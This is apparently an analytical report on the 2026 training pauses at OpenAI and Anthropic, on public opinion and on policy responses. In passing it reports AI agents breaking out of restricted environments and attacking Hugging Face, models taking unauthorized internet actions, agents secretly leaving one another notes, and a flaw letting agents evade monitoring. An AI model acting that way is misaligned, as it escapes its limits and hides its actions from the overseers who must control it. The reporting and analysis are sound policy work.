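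OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. During the exercise, OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

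The pause led to lasting changes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI set the condition for ending its pause and judged whether it had met that condition. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this.

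### Was the alarm sincere?

Reporters and commentators explained these decisions in several ways. The articles quoted here illustrate those explanations, but only a systematic count across many outlets could show how common each one was.

The simplest explanation is that the companies were alarmed. Dupré (2026) was headlined "OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging", but the article's summary more plainly attributed the slowdown to concerns about security and alignment. A lurid headline can make a real problem sound invented, but people outside OpenAI had also found evidence of this one. Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its systems before it knew who was responsible. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine test.

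Some informed observers believed OpenAI. Helen Toner, who was on the board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and had little reason to flatter the company, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought the effort was legitimate, and said more researchers would have left without a pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, so keeping the rest may also have been a motive. That would be compatible with sincere concern, since the researchers who might leave were worried too.

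Even if OpenAI was sincere, its safeguards may not have been good enough. Forlini pointed out in August that nobody could judge them properly because OpenAI had not yet published its technical report on the attack. One new safeguard was closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, but earlier research had shown that this reasoning does not always reveal what a model is trying to do. OpenAI said it knew of this weakness and had designed its training to reduce it.

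### The marketing charge

A company that warns its model is dangerous is also saying that it is powerful. If it says the model might break into almost anything, it is advertising to everyone who wants a model that good at computer security. This is why critics have described companies' restraint as marketing ever since GPT-2.

Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes", OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks), reported for the business outlet Yicai that some Chinese readers online called the August pause a fashionable form of marketing. Others asked what evidence outsiders could see that OpenAI had improved its security. Another suspicion was that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell such a run from a real safety pause.

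Russian experts reacted similarly in September. BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (OpenAI announced a pause in the AI race, but experts didn't believe it) reported doubts that OpenAI would give its competitors time and suggestions that public relations played a part.

Whether the charge is fair depends partly on what OpenAI gave up. OpenAI's statement mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Liu gives OpenAI's revenue from April to June as $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day, so even the higher estimate equals about five hours of revenue. If computing had been the only cost, OpenAI would have gained a lot of favorable attention for relatively little money.

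The monitoring is a better sign of commitment because OpenAI has to keep paying for it, and a publicity campaign wouldn't need such an expensive system. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't apply to all its computing. The Next Web put it in the headline *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

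OpenAI also admitted unflattering facts. It had not been applying its closest monitoring to all training runs that used tools. Its staff said that agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without employees knowing. Altman said in an interview that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". These admissions make it unlikely that the August pause was only marketing, but OpenAI may still have presented a necessary repair as a principled choice. That would explain why it said it was "pacing" development when its first job was to secure its own systems.

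The excuse theory is harder to test. A company could claim to pause for safety when the real reason was a disappointing training run, and nothing OpenAI published would reveal this. Evaluators with access to the training records could detect it, which is one argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

### Rivals, chips and share sales

The other explanations are commercial. TechCrunch asked in April whether Anthropic was restricting Mythos to protect the internet or to protect Anthropic. A competitor that can send a model many questions can use the answers to train its own model, which is called *distillation*. Limiting access to a few dozen known organizations makes that much harder. Mythos was also expensive to run, and some commentators thought Anthropic lacked the chips to offer it to everyone.

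Worries about hacking, copying or a chip shortage would each have led Anthropic to limit access in April, so that decision doesn't show which mattered most. Its choices in June are better evidence. A company mainly afraid of copying would have kept its best models from the public, but Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. A company mainly short of chips could have raised its price or limited everyone's use, without building the safeguards Anthropic used to treat some requests differently. Anthropic's choices fit a concern about hacking best, though it might also have welcomed the reduced risk of copying and demand for chips, and new chips may have influenced the June release date.

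The restriction probably cost Anthropic some early sales, but it did the company little harm. Liu reports that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion from April to June, far more than OpenAI, although Mythos was unavailable to most customers for nearly all of that time.

A desire to hold off rivals doesn't explain OpenAI's pauses well, since stopping its own training helps competitors catch up. That motive would make more sense if every company stopped together, which is what people mean when they call a joint slowdown a cartel. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did tell reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating across companies and countries. But Anthropic didn't join the pause. It had said four days earlier that it didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. A chip shortage doesn't explain OpenAI's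 pauses well either, because the company responded by using more chips for monitoring.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which Axios treated as important background. This could encourage or discourage restraint, since investors might like a careful company but also want growth. Liu reports that some OpenAI shareholders were already disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18 percent in a quarter, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Altman said new models would still arrive soon but that the pause would affect later releases.

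In August the two companies faced similar pressure to prepare for a share sale but made opposite decisions, so the coming sales can't explain the pause by themselves. They may explain some of OpenAI's candor, though. American companies that sell shares must disclose important risks, and investors can sue those that hide them, so OpenAI had a legal reason to admit its problems whether or not it paused.

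Axios presented the disagreement as a standoff in which OpenAI "blinks first". That wording makes a pause look like losing, which is an odd way to describe a company repairing systems that its own agents had broken through. If executives expect such coverage, they have one more reason not to stop. The article was otherwise more careful, noting that both companies were limiting some releases but "neither is stopping".

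### What Americans think about the speed of AI

The press argued about the companies' motives, but pollsters mostly asked about the pace of AI development. The most detailed national poll from around the time of the second pause came from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent described the pace as "too fast", 27 percent as "about right" and 8 percent as "too slow".

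Some of those people answered before OpenAI announced its September pause, and the question was about AI in general, not OpenAI's conduct. It therefore can't show whether people approved of the pause. Earlier polls at least make it possible to check whether the summer's events changed opinion about speed:

- In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were not sure (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)).
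- In May, 71 percent told YouGov and The Economist that it was developing too quickly (TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*).

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before any company paused, and the polls don't show that the companies' alarm produced a surge of public alarm. The share who thought so was about the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's late-September poll, despite the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and two pauses. However, Pew counted people who were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75 percent said "too quickly", a higher share than in AP-NORC's poll. The polls differ too much to establish that the share fell.

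*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC's summary of the poll, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "too fast". Younger adults were more concerned than people over 60.

People mean different things when they say that AI is moving too fast. A safety advocate and a critic of technology could both choose "too fast" and want quite different policies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, feared that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but said the speed "doesn't really bother me".

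### "Careful", "slow", "pause" and "never"

Support for restraint depends heavily on how a question describes it. In a 1941 experiment, the pollster Donald Rugg asked two similar groups of Americans about public speeches against democracy. In one group, 62 percent said the country should not allow them, but in the other, only 46 percent said it should forbid them, which means the same thing. People seem reluctant to endorse a harsh word even when they accept its meaning.

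An equivalent experiment on AI would ask randomly chosen groups about the same policy and change only the verb. The figures in the table instead come from two surveys in late 2025 whose questions differed in several ways, so they can only suggest how much the wording matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, ran one, and the advocacy group Public Citizen lists more results from that survey. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the other, a Fox News poll of registered voters.

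| What people supported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A careful approach to manage potential risks | About 80% | Fox News, December 2025 |
| "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| No expert-level AI for now: either never, or not until proven controllable and safe | 57% | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
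| Never developing expert-level AI | 17% | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |

Support falls as the proposal gets stricter, most sharply when the restriction is permanent. In September 2026, a CBS News poll reported in *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The poll question about an immediate pause states that the pause would end once AI is "proven to be safe", and respondents can imagine that this will take a few months. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the same condition could take decades to meet. Someone who said yes to the pollster might oppose a pause that long, particularly if it delayed a medicine they needed. The 64 percent who said yes supported a pause that would end, but their answers are little evidence of how long a pause they would accept.

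"Slow, heavily regulated" has a different problem, because it combines two policies. Someone who wants new models tested like medicines but doesn't mind how quickly companies develop them would have to accept or reject both together.

Fox's poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, which both Fox's headline and Public Citizen described as "go slow". But a company can be careful without being slow, for instance by using a larger staff to test its models more thoroughly. Mark Zuckerberg could sincerely choose "careful" while opposing a coordinated slowdown.

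The Fox question is still useful because its alternative to caution included the argument that politicians most often make against slowing down, and voters chose caution anyway. AP-NORC found something similar in September 2026. About eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government's AI policy to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of helping the country compete with nations like China.

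### Trust and priorities

People can want AI development to slow down and still distrust a company that says it is slowing down, but polls about the pace of development don't measure that distrust. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had become more skeptical of how businesses use it. Gallup described public trust as already low. Its survey, run with Bentley University, covers all kinds of businesses that use AI, so it doesn't show whether people trust AI developers such as OpenAI more or less than other businesses that use it.

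Labow reports that in an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. Only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it. But people who distrust politicians on AI don't necessarily trust the companies. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her classes, complained to the Associated Press that the government was letting the companies "do whatever they want". Someone with that view would probably not accept a company's promise to restrain itself in place of a rule.

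In polls, people also agree more on wanting limits than on who should set them. Voters in the Fox poll were divided over who should regulate AI, and only about one in ten chose the president.

A third question is how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Only about half said it of promoting innovation. But respondents were rating goals within AI policy and didn't have to weigh AI against food prices or health care, as they do when they vote. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers had become prominent in several major races by October, but a candidate can campaign against a data center because of electricity bills without mentioning the AI models companies train there.

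## Whether these reactions change policy

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but a government can ignore a majority whose members vote on other issues. People who argue about pauses make three claims about how reactions turn into policy, and often run them together:

1. Public alarm moves governments to act.
2. Radical demands make moderate ones easier to win.
3. Voluntary restraint by companies weakens the demand for law.

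All three could be true at once. A frightening incident might make voters want a law, a senator's call for a ban might make a milder bill look reasonable, and a promise by the companies might then persuade Congress to drop both. Researchers have run experiments on company restraint and radical demands, mostly using environmental and animal campaigns. The best evidence on public alarm is what governments did after the 2023 pause letter and in autumn 2026.

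### Does voluntary restraint weaken the demand for law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict environmental laws by taking modest steps themselves. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

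Token gestures may influence officials too. In his own summary for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explains that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that regulation looks unnecessary. He gives the example of stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading during a crash and may discourage governments from imposing a tax.

Public pressure can also lead companies to restrain themselves. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When the regulator is present, the company restrains itself to head off regulation, while activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. A voluntary pause is therefore a partial success for campaigners who wanted a law, though the company can later end it.

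The environmental result may not carry over fully to AI. A company that joins an environmental program usually implies that it has the problem under control. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI restrained themselves while warning that the industry was moving too fast, and Amodei asked for legislation. People who hear that may want a law more, though they may also not believe the companies. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

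*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing this for AI. In its conjoint experiment, people in seven countries compared imaginary policies with randomly varied features. Overall, they preferred public governance to self-regulation by technology companies, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. But the experiment measured only preferences, and someone who prefers a law can still stop pressing for one after a company makes a promise.

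Polling by an advocacy group has the same limitation. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters chose required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. But another of its results resembles the environmental findings. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. The milder option drew away about a third of the ban's supporters, though it was a set of rules rather than a company's promise.

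A direct test would describe a real voluntary agreement to half the participants, chosen at random, and then ask everyone whether they wanted a binding law. No such experiment on AI appears to have been published.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about two campaign groups. The first had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or radical tactics. The second was moderate, and its description never changed.

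In the animal rights study, the radical aim was to end all human use of animal products, and the radical tactics included dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. In the climate study, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, instead of phasing them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. Its radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

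The table gives average support for the second, moderate group. The studies used different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| What participants read about the first group | Animal rights study | Climate study |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
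| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both studies, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of support to the 56th. Participants saw the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support in either study.

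This is a problem for the argument that demanding a total ban on superintelligence makes a modest law easier to pass. Most advocates of a general halt have radical aims but use peaceful tactics, such as marching, lobbying and drafting bills. The first two rows of the table are the closest comparison to their case, and the differences between those rows are small enough to be due to chance.

In the animal rights study, radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times as much as the moderate group gained. In six other experiments, described by Stanford GSB, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

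Later research found similar but uneven effects. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments in which participants read invented newspaper articles, one about a campaign for sustainable food at a British university (485 participants) and the other about a campaign against fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British study, but in the American one it only reduced support for the radicals. Researchers have also studied a real protest, surveying 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of the protesters was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth within two weeks.

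Conditions in the two experiments favored the moderates. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about both groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely, and that nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Opponents of an AI pause would try to persuade people of that. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence after the threat that locked down OpenAI's offices in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Such statements might strengthen the contrast, but only among people who know that the two groups are separate.

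The experiments also measured support for campaign groups, not the votes of legislators. A radical bill could plausibly help a moderate one even if no voter changes their mind, because a company that fears a ban may accept an audit it would otherwise have fought. The experiments don't test this effect.

Another worry is that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalization initiative. People who had read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems, and the University of Zurich quotes Hoes as concluding that concern about long-term risks doesn't automatically displace concern about present ones. So safety advocates don't necessarily undercut critics of technology by talking about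 catastrophe, though they may not help them either.

### What governments took from the 2023 letter

No government imposed the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for, but governments did adopt some of the longer-term policies it listed. The list included oversight of highly capable systems, audits, watermarks and public money for safety research.

The clearest link between these reactions and policy is in Europe. On April 17, 2023, less than four weeks after the letter, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for such systems and called for a world summit. The final Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks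 and report incidents. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Even here, the letter was one influence among several. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, governments were discussing general-purpose AI by 2022, and ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the subject. The letter probably made the rules easier to pass, but Europe might well have adopted similar ones without it.

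The pause letter had less influence on American legislators. In May 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, who suggested licensing powerful models, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, wanted safeguards but opposed halting development outright, because other countries would continue. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded publicly to a different warning, a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023. He said that people would be concerned by the reports and that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. A week later he announced a summit. Twenty-eight countries signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration that November, and Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes.

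*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats this sequence as evidence that expert warnings triggered rapid political action. That seems right for the summit. The paper also cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which about 60 percent supported the six-month pause. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings increased public interest in regulation. If both papers are right, the experts influenced officials directly, without much of a public movement. This would also fit the complaint in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that policymakers don't really listen to citizens' concerns about AI.

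The White House's response in 2023 is a useful test of the fear that voluntary promises prevent laws. In July, seven companies promised President Biden that they would, among other things, have outsiders test their models before release. Three months later Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The promises therefore didn't prevent a binding rule, although they may have helped to keep it mild. (Public letters weren't the only influence. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film.)

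President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, although Americans were still worried about AI. International attention also shifted at the Paris summit that February, where leaders talked mostly about investment and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration.

### From the September warnings to the accord

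The September 2026 warnings reached Congress within days. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, and by September 10 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said the resignation was a large part of the motive.

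Another senator, Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego, cited the press directly when he requested a new committee on AI. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* bases the request on the Wall Street Journal's reporting on Coxon. This is about as direct as evidence of influence gets, though Gallego asked for a committee rather than a limit on AI.

LaCasse's headline credits cyberattacks instead, but the two explanations are hard to separate. Coxon's warning might have attracted much less attention if OpenAI's agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Senators could point to the attack as a concrete event, and the resignation gave them a reason to act that week.

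Congress still didn't act before the election. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump opposed regulation. The next day McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to doing so, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. By September 28, the only measure that could plausibly pass was one on electricity costs, which News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called "relatively toothless".

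On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that companies should establish when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
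2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, but it acknowledges that governments may eventually want to make the measures law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

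None of the four layers would slow development, and none specifies when a company must stop. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company could decide for itself what to do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, puts the 2023 White House commitments among arrangements that depend on reputation, contracts and mutual pressure. It argues that some forms of verification need a trusted third party, which pure self-regulation doesn't provide. The accord's outside auditors could fill that role if someone independent accredited them.

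The security incidents explain the accord's contents better than public opinion does. The clause about hacking closely matches what Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed about their own models, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to those failures. Public alarm may explain why the president wanted a ceremony five weeks before an election. Lobbying could explain why the accord contained no penalties, but so could Trump's own views, which on this subject were much the same as what Meta and Nvidia wanted.

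The accord resembles the programs that Malhotra and colleagues studied, since it is modest and covers nearly all the leading American developers. David Sacks used it as they would predict, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The accord can't have stopped a bill that autumn, because Congress had already run out of time and Trump had opposed regulation before anyone signed. It also didn't quiet the critics. A week later, Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reported more demands for regulation and little interest from the White House. If the accord does weaken support for a law, it will more likely do so in 2027, when Congress has a bill to vote on.

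### Trump and China

By October 2, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bad relations therefore don't fully explain his refusal. It fits better with his long-standing wish to stay ahead, which he had already given as his reason for ruling out a slowdown.

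Public alarm doesn't seem to have moved Trump on this. He may also have discounted some of it because he believed China was stirring it up. According to a September 1 headline in The Star, Trump said that China was driving American anger at data centers, and residents disagreed.

His administration did impose one binding restriction in 2026, the June order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model around the same time, after talks with officials. Both steps came before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings. The government acted because of a specific security concern, without needing a public campaign.

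### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Whether AI helped them is disputed. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a major campaign issue all over the country, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says it was rarely the headline issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. That is plausible, given how consistently voters favored limits in local referendums the same day, though a vote about electricity bills is weak evidence of how people view superintelligence.

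Politicians had been adjusting to anger about data centers for months. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had courted companies such as Amazon but more recently called on developers to supply their own power or pay for new generation. In the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg survey, 49 percent of respondents opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. Shapiro's change is good evidence that officials respond to public opinion, but also that they may set conditions for data centers when many voters want them rejected.

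The industry's spending did not produce a friendlier Congress. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries into the midterms. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. The super PACs' side had lost nine of them, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), explains that the groups could still call themselves successful because they had also backed many candidates in safe seats.

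Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First, a group that wants more regulation, calling the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February, so AI money was on both sides. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, and they might have lost even without the AI industry's money. White's totals also combine AI with cryptocurrency.

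The spending may have had more effect on what politicians feared than on who won. Before the vote, a legislator could reasonably fear that supporting regulation would attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were already changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. After November, the threat of such advertising looks weaker. Investors also seemed to think the election had changed something, since Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the following days.

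### Congress after the elections

Members of Congress announced several plans ahead of the new session that begins in January 2027. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on chip exports. She also proposed a joint committee modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

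Whitesides said that Americans were rightly concerned, and that politicians too often present the choice as doing nothing or banning AI, which he called "a false choice". He was using the Sanders–Casar ban much as the radical-flank theory predicts, as a contrast that makes his own plans look sensible. But the public seems to have preferred the middle option before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In June, three months earlier, the AI Policy Institute found that voters chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent, and over no regulation by 78 to 8. Whitesides's approach was therefore popular without the ban, though he may have needed the ban to get attention.

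Several officials now cite public concern to explain their actions. As of early December, they had announced a caucus, proposed a committee and drafted bills, which all take little effort. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who is leaving office, wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He doubts that much will follow because technology executives fund politicians and help write the rules for their own companies.

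The president's veto is a more definite obstacle. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the need for Trump's signature to push Congress towards light rules, and welcomes this. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They might get them for a bill on children's safety or electricity costs, but it would be much harder for a legal limit on the speed of frontier AI development, at least while the president considers it a gift to China.

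### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain responded on November 30, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

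Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point, after which it would improve itself without human direction. Anthropic had described the same danger in June, so company warnings and the summer's incidents probably influenced him more than any poll did. He may also have had diplomatic reasons, since Britain hosted the first AI summit in 2023, and a country with no frontier developer as large as OpenAI can gain influence by bringing other countries together.

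The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for a global limit than a group of democracies. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so either country could weaken the compact or ignore it. As described so far, the compact would not slow or stop development.

Seeking international principles first might even delay a British law. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Governments, too, can use a voluntary agreement to put off legislation. If the G20 takes a year to agree on principles, British developers will operate for that year without a dedicated AI law.

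### Which proposals have become binding law

The table sets the main kinds of proposal beside the binding rules that existed in early December 2026.

| Kind of proposal | Binding rules | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on particular uses | Bans on emotion recognition at work and school, on "nudifier" apps and on AI therapy | EU; Illinois (therapy) |
| Limits on data centers | Bans, moratoriums and requirements for a public vote | New York State; towns and counties in several other states |
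| Safety duties for frontier developers | Risk assessments, published safety frameworks and incident reports | EU; California |
| Limits on access and exports | Controls on chip sales; the 19-day order against two Anthropic models | United States, by executive action |
| Pacing | None | None |
| General halt or ban on superintelligence | None (Bloomington's council passed a local ban, but the mayor vetoed it) | None |

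In the Annenberg survey, more Americans say AI is moving too fast than oppose a data center in their own area, yet data center limits have become law and pacing has not, so the size of the majority doesn't explain which proposals succeed. One government could adopt and enforce each of the successful proposals without waiting for anyone else. Where residents could vote on a data center directly, they didn't need to persuade a governor or a president. A pacing law has to get past Trump, and its supporters also have to explain what China would do.

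Safety duties for developers are the closest thing to a national or regional limit on frontier AI, and in the United States they exist only in state law, which a federal law could override. In June, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of the large technology companies, attacked a bipartisan House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer set stricter rules. Only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI. But a Congress under pressure to pass something and a president who will sign only a bill that regulates lightly could agree on a federal standard weaker than the California law it replaced.
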